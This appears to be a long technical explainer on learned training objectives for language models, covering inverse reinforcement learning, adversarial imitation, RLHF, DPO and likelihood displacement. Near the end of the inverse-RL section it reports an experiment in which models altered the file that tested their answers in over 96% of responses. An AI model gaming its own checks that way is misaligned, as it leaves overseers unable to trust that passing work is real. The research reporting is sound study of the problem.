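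Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes a way to predict, before training starts, which behaviours a set of preference data will strengthen or suppress, and to trace each one to the examples responsible. According to Ai2, the research institute that makes the open Olmo models, Goodfire used Olmo to test whether the method could find the source of a known fault and reveal behaviour changes that nobody had thought to look for. Developers can respond by changing either the data or the training process, so the method is equally useful whether they blame the examples or the loss.

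## Learning an objective from demonstrations

Most learned targets and token weights need feedback from outside the training text, such as test problems or a program that checks answers, but a developer can also learn an objective from demonstrations alone. An algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrations are good responses, and the developer then trains the model on its own text to increase that reward. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. They first developed it for robots and other agents, where it is often easier to show the right behaviour than to write a formula for it. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) proposed it for language models as an alternative to rewards fitted to people's comparisons of responses.

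### Finding a reward that explains the examples

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every response earns zero, for instance, then every response is optimal, including the demonstrated ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. The maximum-entropy version makes it manageable by assuming that better responses are exponentially more likely:

$$p_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y)}}{Z_\phi(x)}, \qquad Z_\phi(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r_\phi(x,y')}$$

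Here $r_\phi$ is a reward with adjustable parameters $\phi$. This is the same distribution that a model reaches when it maximises reward plus entropy. The algorithm then chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \log Z_\phi(x) \,\bigr]$$

The gradient is a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\bigr]$$

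Each training step raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers the reward of the model's own responses. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the average feature values of the demonstrated responses minus those of the model's, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes.

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations cite a source, the model initially cites one half the time, and the reward is $w$ for citing a source and 0 otherwise. Starting from $w = 0$, the gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. A step of size 1 sets $w$ to 0.3, and training on that reward (with the entropy bonus) raises the citation rate to 57%. The next gradient is 0.23, and repeating the update and training raises the rate to 63%. The process stops at $w = \ln 4 = 1.386$, where the model cites sources 80% of the time.

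*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) formulates learning an objective from demonstrations as a bilevel optimization problem. The outer objective is the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the inner problem is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Likelihood is still the measure of success, but it no longer updates the model directly.

### A case with an exact solution

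Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, study a similar bilevel problem. They choose the reward that gives the data the highest likelihood after policy-gradient training:

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\theta^*(r)}(y \mid x)\bigr] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(r) = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(\hat{y}, y)\bigr] + \lambda\, H(p_\theta)$$

The reward compares the model's output $\hat{y}$ with the observed output $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the entropy bonus $H$. They solve the problem exactly when the data and the model are both Gaussian and the reward is a weighted squared distance, $-(\hat{y}-y)^\top U (\hat{y}-y)$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data around its mean, the best weights are

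$$U^* = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

With a single output, the derivation is short. Let the data have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the model predict a mean $m$ and a variance $b$. The inner objective is

$$-u\bigl(b + \sigma^2 + (m-\mu)^2\bigr) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log b + \text{constant}$$

which is highest at $m = \mu$ and $b = \lambda/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when $b = \sigma^2$, so the best weight is $u = \lambda/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, that is 0.125. Plain squared distance, with $u = 1$, would shrink the model's variance to 0.5 and raise the average NLL from 2.11 to 4.57 nats. The noisier the data, the less the reward should punish a miss.

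With the best weight, the inner objective becomes $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, \mu)$ plus a constant, where $\mu$ now stands for the whole data distribution, so the method minimises reverse KL. In this idealised case the model can match the data exactly, so forward and reverse KL have the same minimum and the learned reward leads to the same model as NLL. The learned reward can make a difference only by changing the path training takes, or when the model fits the data imperfectly.

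The experiments show some differences of this kind. On a dataset of credit card defaults, accuracy was 79.8% with NLL and 82.0% with a reward based on an estimated covariance. Another task was to predict how a simulated robot moves, using data from a moderately skilled controller. Compared with direct NLL training, a reward learned by implicit differentiation reduced the squared error from 4.59 to 2.31 but raised the NLL from 0.73 to 2.32, even though the reward was learned to maximise likelihood. Benechehab and colleagues did not test language models, and squared distance has no obvious equivalent for two pieces of text.

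### Telling demonstrations from the model's text

For text, the usual approach is to learn the comparison. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that a response is a demonstration and not the model's own work:

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\bigl[\log D(x,y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(x,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

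The model earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its responses as demonstrations. A perfect discriminator outputs $\mu/(\mu + p_\theta)$, the probability that a response is a demonstration. In the earlier example, where 80% of demonstrations and 50% of the model's responses cite a source, this probability is $0.8/1.3 = 0.62$ for responses with a source and $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ for those without. If the model overshoots to 95%, these become 0.46 and 0.80, and the reward starts to favour leaving sources out. The discriminator therefore needs regular updates as the model changes, because a frozen one would keep rewarding more citations.

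The choice of reward determines which divergence the model minimises. If the reward is the log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, then with a perfect discriminator it equals $\log(\mu/p_\theta)$. A policy-gradient step then follows the slope of the reverse KL, as in the Gaussian case, but here the algorithm needs only samples from $\mu$, not a formula for it.

Adversarial training is notoriously unstable. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had to start GAIL from models already trained with NLL, and found it very hard to stabilise on Google's PaLM 2. Most of their experiments used a method without a discriminator, a version of inverse soft Q-learning, which adds one term to the ordinary loss:

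$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\,\bigl(z_{x_t} - \gamma V_{t+1}\bigr)^2, \qquad V_t = \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The logits $z$ in the first formula are those at position $t$, $V_{t+1}$ uses the logits at the next position, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so NLL doesn't determine that number. The extra term uses it to tie each token's logit to the model's state after the token. The difference in brackets is an implicit reward for the token, up to scale. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss is plain NLL.

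They tested this on summarisation, translation and school maths, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose slightly and output variety rose more. The method can learn from the fixed dataset alone. On the largest T5 model they used, an update took about 31% longer than with NLL. In a version that also trained on some of the model's own text, the implicit rewards correlated at 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, compared with −0.05 for rewards extracted from a model trained with NLL. On maths, the correlation with correctness was only 0.17.

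### Reasoning without a checker

Demonstrations often give an answer without the reasoning behind it. To maximise the likelihood of such an answer $a$ to a question $q$, a model that reasons before answering would need $\sum_z p_\theta(z, a \mid q)$, a sum over every possible line of reasoning $z$, which nobody can compute. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum by learning a reward for answers and leaving reinforcement learning to find reasoning that earns it. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both writer and critic. A training round works as follows:

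1. The algorithm draws a batch of questions with demonstrated answers, and the model reasons about each question and writes several answers of its own.
2. The critic compares each new answer with the demonstrated one and picks the one it thinks is the demonstration, or declares a tie.
3. The writer earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer, part of a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise.
4. The critic judges a mixture of new pairs and pairs from earlier rounds. It earns 1 point for finding the demonstration and part of a point for a tie.
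5. A GRPO update trains the model in both roles, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a tie is worth 0.6 to the writer and 0.55 to the critic, and that in four comparisons the critic picks the writer's answer once, declares a tie once and picks the demonstration twice. The writer's rewards are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The first two are above the average of 0.4, so the update makes those answers more likely and the other two less likely. A critic that can't tell two answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie.

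The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of harder maths problems. For poetry, the score is how often OpenAI's GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the demonstrated one.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath, 7B (%) | Poetry, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
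| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RL with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO's gain comes partly from its learned comparison, not from on-policy training alone. One baseline also trained on the model's own reasoning, but its reward was based on the probability that the model then gave to the demonstrated answer. It reached 2.2% on Countdown, 49.3% on DeepMath and 3.9% on poetry. RARO also depends on its stabilising tricks. On DeepMath with the smallest model, it scored 41.3%, but removing the store of old pairs lowered this to 35.4%, about the same as SFT (35.7%).

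The maths results are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can learn without a checker. The critic sees the demonstrated answer beside the new one, so it can learn to declare a tie whenever the two agree. Comparing an answer with a known solution is also most of what a maths checker does. Poetry is a better test, although it relies on another language model's judgement of the poems.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations that include the reasoning. They warn that a discriminator trained only to separate demonstrations from model text tends to learn style. They therefore include the model's own solutions among the good examples when the final answer matches the demonstration's, and include demonstrations with inserted errors among the bad examples. This method also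 relies on known answers.

The best version of the method beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Its accuracy depended heavily on how often it gave a reward. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.1% with SFT, 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the end of each solution, and 38.4% when it scored every token. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. The comparison slightly favours the method because it sets the best of three versions against a single SFT run.

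Unlike a fine-tuned model, a learned reward can be used to select solutions and locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues used their reward to choose among 16 solutions, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings. A version of the reward that scored every token located an inserted error to within seven tokens 80.6% of the time for a Llama model, compared with about 33% by chance.

### Matching the features of whole completions

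The feature-matching method mentioned earlier, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), trains on the model's own text without a discriminator. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, start from a measure of how far a model's completions differ from real ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Bigl\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}\bigl[h(x,\hat{y})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\bigl[h(x,y)\bigr] \Bigr\|^2$$

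The features $h$ are activations from a frozen copy of the original model, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. If the features are rich enough, this loss is zero only when the model's distribution matches the data distribution, so it has the same optimum as NLL.

A dataset usually has one real completion per context, so in practice the loss compares the model's average features with the features of that one completion. This version of the loss grew with completion length in a small Qwen model after SFT. Even a perfect model would show some of this growth, because longer real completions differ more from one another. But that part is the same for every model, and EBFT had a lower loss than SFT at every length, by a margin that widened as completions got longer, so at least some of the growth under SFT was avoidable.

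For each context, EBFT samples $n$ short completions, only eight tokens long in the experiments, and gives completion $j$ the reward

$$r_j = 2\,h(\hat{y}_j) \cdot h(y) - \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} h(\hat{y}_j) \cdot h(\hat{y}_k)$$

The first term favours completions that resemble the real one, and the second penalises those that resemble the model's other samples. A policy-gradient step then updates the model, and the algorithm can mix in some ordinary NLL.

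The Microsoft talk *New fine-tuning of language models*, by Lara and Domingo-Enrich, illustrates this with the context "The kids were excited because" and the real completion "it was the last day of school". The model might suggest that the summer break was starting, that the circus was in town or that the weather was nice. Suppose the first suggestion has features $(1,0)$, the same as the real completion, and the other two have features $(0,1)$. The rewards are then 2, −1 and −1. NLL would use only the exact words of the real completion. If all three suggestions had features $(1,0)$, each would earn zero, so the model would gain nothing by repeating itself. According to the talk, Microsoft already uses EBFT internally.

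The table shows each method's best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on coding questions. The reinforcement learning run used unit tests as its reward.

| Training | Solved, greedy decoding (%) | Solved within 16 attempts (%) | Held-out NLL | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 72.8 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RL with unit tests | 53.5 | 75.2 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
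| EBFT | 54.8 | 77.1 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT matched reinforcement learning on accuracy without running any tests, and it had a lower held-out NLL than SFT, even though SFT minimises NLL directly. Reinforcement learning that started from an SFT model was slightly more accurate than EBFT on a single randomly sampled attempt, at 52.9% against 51.0%. All the methods made two passes over the data, but each EBFT update takes longer than an SFT update, so EBFT and SFT were not compared at equal training time.

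It is less clear that matching meaning explains the gains. On raw Python code without instructions or tests, EBFT solved 54.8% of problems and SFT 50.4%, yet their feature losses were almost identical (0.320 and 0.321). Replacing the frozen network's weights with random numbers hurt performance only modestly, and using a larger feature network did not improve it further. Training on the model's own text, with a penalty for sameness, may account for much of the improvement.

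EBFT is close to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty added, its solution is the original model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. But people choose the layers, and the features stay fixed during training, so EBFT's objective is not fully learned. Jelassi and colleagues list learned features as future work. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a discriminator can pick up differences that nobody specified in advance, though keeping the paper's discriminator stable took considerable engineering.

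### What a reward can add to the same examples

A reward inferred from demonstrations contains no new labels. Swamy and colleagues point out that going through a reward can only lose information about the data, and that sampling from the model can't create any. In one case the detour changes nothing at all. Let the reward be the model's own log-probability, so that the gradient for the reward becomes

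$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The second term equals $\sum_y \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so only the SFT gradient remains. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a variant of SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as better than the model's own samples. A reward can change the result only if it generalises differently from the model or the training uses it differently.

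In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) take the second route. They prove that SFT already learns an implicit reward for every token, extract that reward from the fine-tuned model, and use it to train the model further with reinforcement learning. The resulting models beat the SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks.

For models trained with NLL, Foster and colleagues' theorem weakens another common argument for inverse reinforcement learning. The argument, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats, is that imitation errors grow with the square of the sequence length.

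Differences in generalisation are easier to see when the reward is simple. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the discriminator to eight features of a response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its length and its mix of topics. The paper's method, PARED, learns how these features and their combinations distinguish demonstrations from the model's text. A developer can read the learned coefficients, which is impossible with most reward models. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1's answers for adults and for children. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained Qwen2.5-3B to the original, excluding ties.

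| Training | 4,000 demonstrations (%) | 500 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 |

The model learned more from the simple reward than from SFT when there were few examples. With many examples, SFT alone was better than the reward alone, but training on the reward still taught the model something more from the same demonstrations. A larger model supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so some information came from outside the demonstrations. Those scores don't explain the whole gain, since maximising them directly after SFT lowered the result to 73.8%.

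A discriminator learns whichever differences are easiest to detect, and these may not be the ones that matter. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs using only a discriminator, it learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes were correct no more often. On stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Training was more stable when the discriminator was given short summaries of plot, style and tone, so people still influence which differences can affect the reward.

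Damani and colleagues' main method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's score by a checker's result, so a response must be correct as well as look human-written. In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small, while models trained by reinforcement learning with the checker alone tended to rewrite the whole program.

They also tried a number puzzle in which the model could cheat by altering the file that tested its answer. Reinforcement learning after SFT led to cheating in over 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common in the model's text, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of model output. They don't expect this to prevent cheating in every case. A discriminator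 only penalises what is more common in the model's text than in the demonstrations, so it would not remove a fault that is equally common in both.

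## Preference training as a learned objective

When the demonstrations share a model's faults, people can still compare two of its responses and choose the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from these judgements, then trains the model to increase it. It is the best-known example of a learned objective for language models, although people still choose much of that objective by hand.

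### From judgements to a reward

A labeller sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, assumes that each response has a score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one to the other depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

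A gap of 0 predicts that people choose each response half the time. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. To learn the scores, developers usually take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

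where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This is the negative log-likelihood of the labeller's choice. Developers therefore still use maximum likelihood in RLHF, but they apply it to judgements about text instead of the text itself.

The earlier results about a perfect fit also apply here. If 80% of labellers prefer the first of two responses, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, where the predicted preference is also 80%. If the dataset contains only one label for each pair, a flexible reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps without limit. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

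In the second stage, the language model learns to maximise the reward while staying close to a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of SFT:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. The best possible policy has a simple form:

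$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the rarer answer scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the rarer answer's share rises to 23%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to 99.96%. The same learned reward can thus lead to very different behaviour, depending on a number that no labeller supplied.

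RLHF is usually not a bilevel method in the strict sense, because the reward model's loss doesn't depend on the resulting language model. The language model affects the reward model only if the developer collects comparisons of the new language model's responses and fits the reward model again.

### The original case for leaving likelihood

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on GPT-3-style models, gave an early and influential argument for preference training. It argued that maximising the likelihood of human summaries has three problems. The loss penalises an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym, rewards the model for giving probability to every human summary, including the bad ones, and leaves the model with exposure bias.

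The researchers used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts whose authors had added short summaries. Labellers compared pairs of summaries from several sources, including the posts' authors and current versions of the model. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, optimised the language model against it with PPO, and repeated the cycle as they collected more labels. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

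Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones Reddit users wrote for their own posts 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of the feedback-trained model of that size to the human ones about 65% of the time.

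One of their side experiments tested likelihood more directly, by checking whether the probability of a summary under the supervised model could predict which of two summaries a labeller would prefer. When both summaries came from feedback-trained models, and so were fairly good, it did no better than chance, and using a larger supervised model did not reliably help. The reward model was right 62% of the time.

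The main comparison does not show that the likelihood loss caused the supervised models' weaker results, because the feedback-trained models also benefited from thousands of hours of paid labelling. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the natural control, a supervised model trained on an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations. Their results do support the cost claim, because they show that a model can learn to write better summaries than the ones it was given, without anyone having to write those better summaries.

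### Direct Preference Optimization

Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to fit the language model to the comparisons in a single step. Their derivation starts from the formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

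$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and a labeller always compares two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

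$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. The gradient is

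$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first gradient in the last bracket is the one SFT would use on the preferred response, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected response. The factor in front is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the model equals the reference. It falls to 0.05 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 points higher than the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this factor.

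On the TL;DR data, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. SFT on the preferred summaries alone barely improved the starting model, so the rejected summaries provided useful information. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the paper's PPO baseline may not have been the best possible.

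DPO learns a reward, but people fix the rest of the objective when they write the loss. They choose the link function, the regulariser and the reference model. The link function is the logistic curve $\sigma$, which converts a reward gap into a probability. Using it assumes that preferences fit on a single scale, which may fail for a group. If one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. The regulariser depends on the choice of KL and the value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Changing any of these parts gives a different loss, and researchers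 have proposed many such losses by hand and found some by automated search.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability may shift to a response that was not in the comparison data.

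Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, an effect called displacement, even when a model is trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the notable gains went to versions of "Yes" with different spacing or capitals.

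This happens because words share parameters. If a model could adjust each logit separately, a DPO step would raise the preferred word's logit and lower the rejected word's, so the preferred word would always become more likely. In a real network, each word's logit is the dot product of a vector for that word and a hidden vector for the context. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which raises the logit of every word whose vector points in a similar direction.

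Suppose the vectors are $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,-1)$ for "Yes", with starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. "No" minus "Never" is $(0,-1)$, because the subtraction cancels the component they share. Moving the hidden vector three units in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 3 and raises "Yes" by 3. The probabilities become 0.28, 0.002 and 0.71. "No" is now 161 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now outputs "Yes" most of the time.

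For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similar the hidden vectors of the two responses are, and find that the pairs with the highest scores cause the most displacement. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented this drop.

Similarity may not be the only cause. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trace falling rewards to the choice of reference model. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which is never positive. If SFT has taught the reference model to write responses like the preferred ones, their average probability has to fall as soon as training changes the model. This can't be the whole explanation,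 since Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped SFT. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity. It also notes that DPO tends to hurt performance in maths, where few responses are correct and probability lost by the preferred response is likely to move to a wrong one.

Displacement also persists once it starts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on TL;DR, 99.99% of the preferred summaries that had lost probability in the first pass over the data lost more in the second. The figure was 10.91% with a variant of DPO that uses a different divergence. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that preferred responses also lose probability on test data.

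A common remedy is to add the SFT loss back:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the three-word example, the added term pushes "Yes" down in proportion to its probability, which plain DPO never does directly. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the term as a constraint that keeps the preferred responses above some minimum likelihood while training widens the gap. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports using $\alpha = 0.2$ and describes the term as crucial for performance. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar fix, a penalty that applies only when a preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

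*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the combined DPO and NLL loss on school maths problems, using pairs of the model's own solutions. Preferred solutions lost probability under plain DPO, and adding the NLL term prevented this and improved accuracy. The DPO term was still needed to separate preferred from rejected solutions, because SFT on the preferred solutions raised the probability of both by almost as much. Several rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6%, though the NLL term accounts for only part of that gain.

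Combining DPO with an NLL term has its own problems. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the weight on the DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns to separate a pair, while $\alpha$ stays fixed, so the NLL term gradually dominates and the model may overfit. A model can also get worse at other tasks even when its preferred responses stay likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using $\alpha = 0.5$ and a version of DPO that averages over tokens. The preferred responses kept about the same probability, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, a task absent from the preference data, fell by 30 points.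 Yuan did not run a version without the NLL term, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the loss caused the drop.

### Why a separate reward model might help

DPO and two-stage RLHF use the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it is not obvious why one should work better. Swamy and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two are equivalent if optimisation is exact and the models are equally expressive. Here, a global reward model reads a finished response and outputs one score, while a local one sums the log-probabilities that some language model gives to the response's tokens.

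Fitting a reward to the comparisons and fitting a policy directly both minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward is $r = \log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the policy that direct fitting would have found. Maximising reward plus entropy then gives a policy proportional to $e^{r} = e^{\log \hat p} = \hat p$, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy that maximum likelihood would have produced in one step. With a reference model and a KL penalty, the result also requires that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies. Both results hold regardless of the amount of preference data and the range of responses it covers.

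One experiment compared offline and online DPO on TL;DR, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. It was designed so that the two versions differed only in the use of a separate reward model. The offline version ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the online version, a global reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked 25 of the policy's own summaries for each post, and DPO then trained on the best and worst of them. Both versions used the same optimiser, settings and number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate against the human summaries was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human labels.

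They then tested possible explanations for the gap. New information about human preferences can't be the cause, since sampling creates none. Better control over distance from the reference model can't explain the whole gap either, since both versions used the same regulariser. If extra samples made the optimisation easier, adding more should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. Training everything on a narrower set of summaries from a single model didn't remove the advantage of a further online round. Global reward models did predict held-out human choices better than local ones, and were better at picking the best of many new summaries, but this doesn't explain why two nearly identical networks should differ when they learn from the same data.

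Their preferred answer is that judging is often simpler than producing, which they call the generation-verification gap. A global reward model has to recognise a good summary, while a local one has to score each token as it appears and so must predict where each possible opening is likely to lead. Judging the pun about spies also takes less foresight than writing it. If training tends to find simple functions first, limited data will be enough to learn a simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are best for some simple reward model, instead of all policies.

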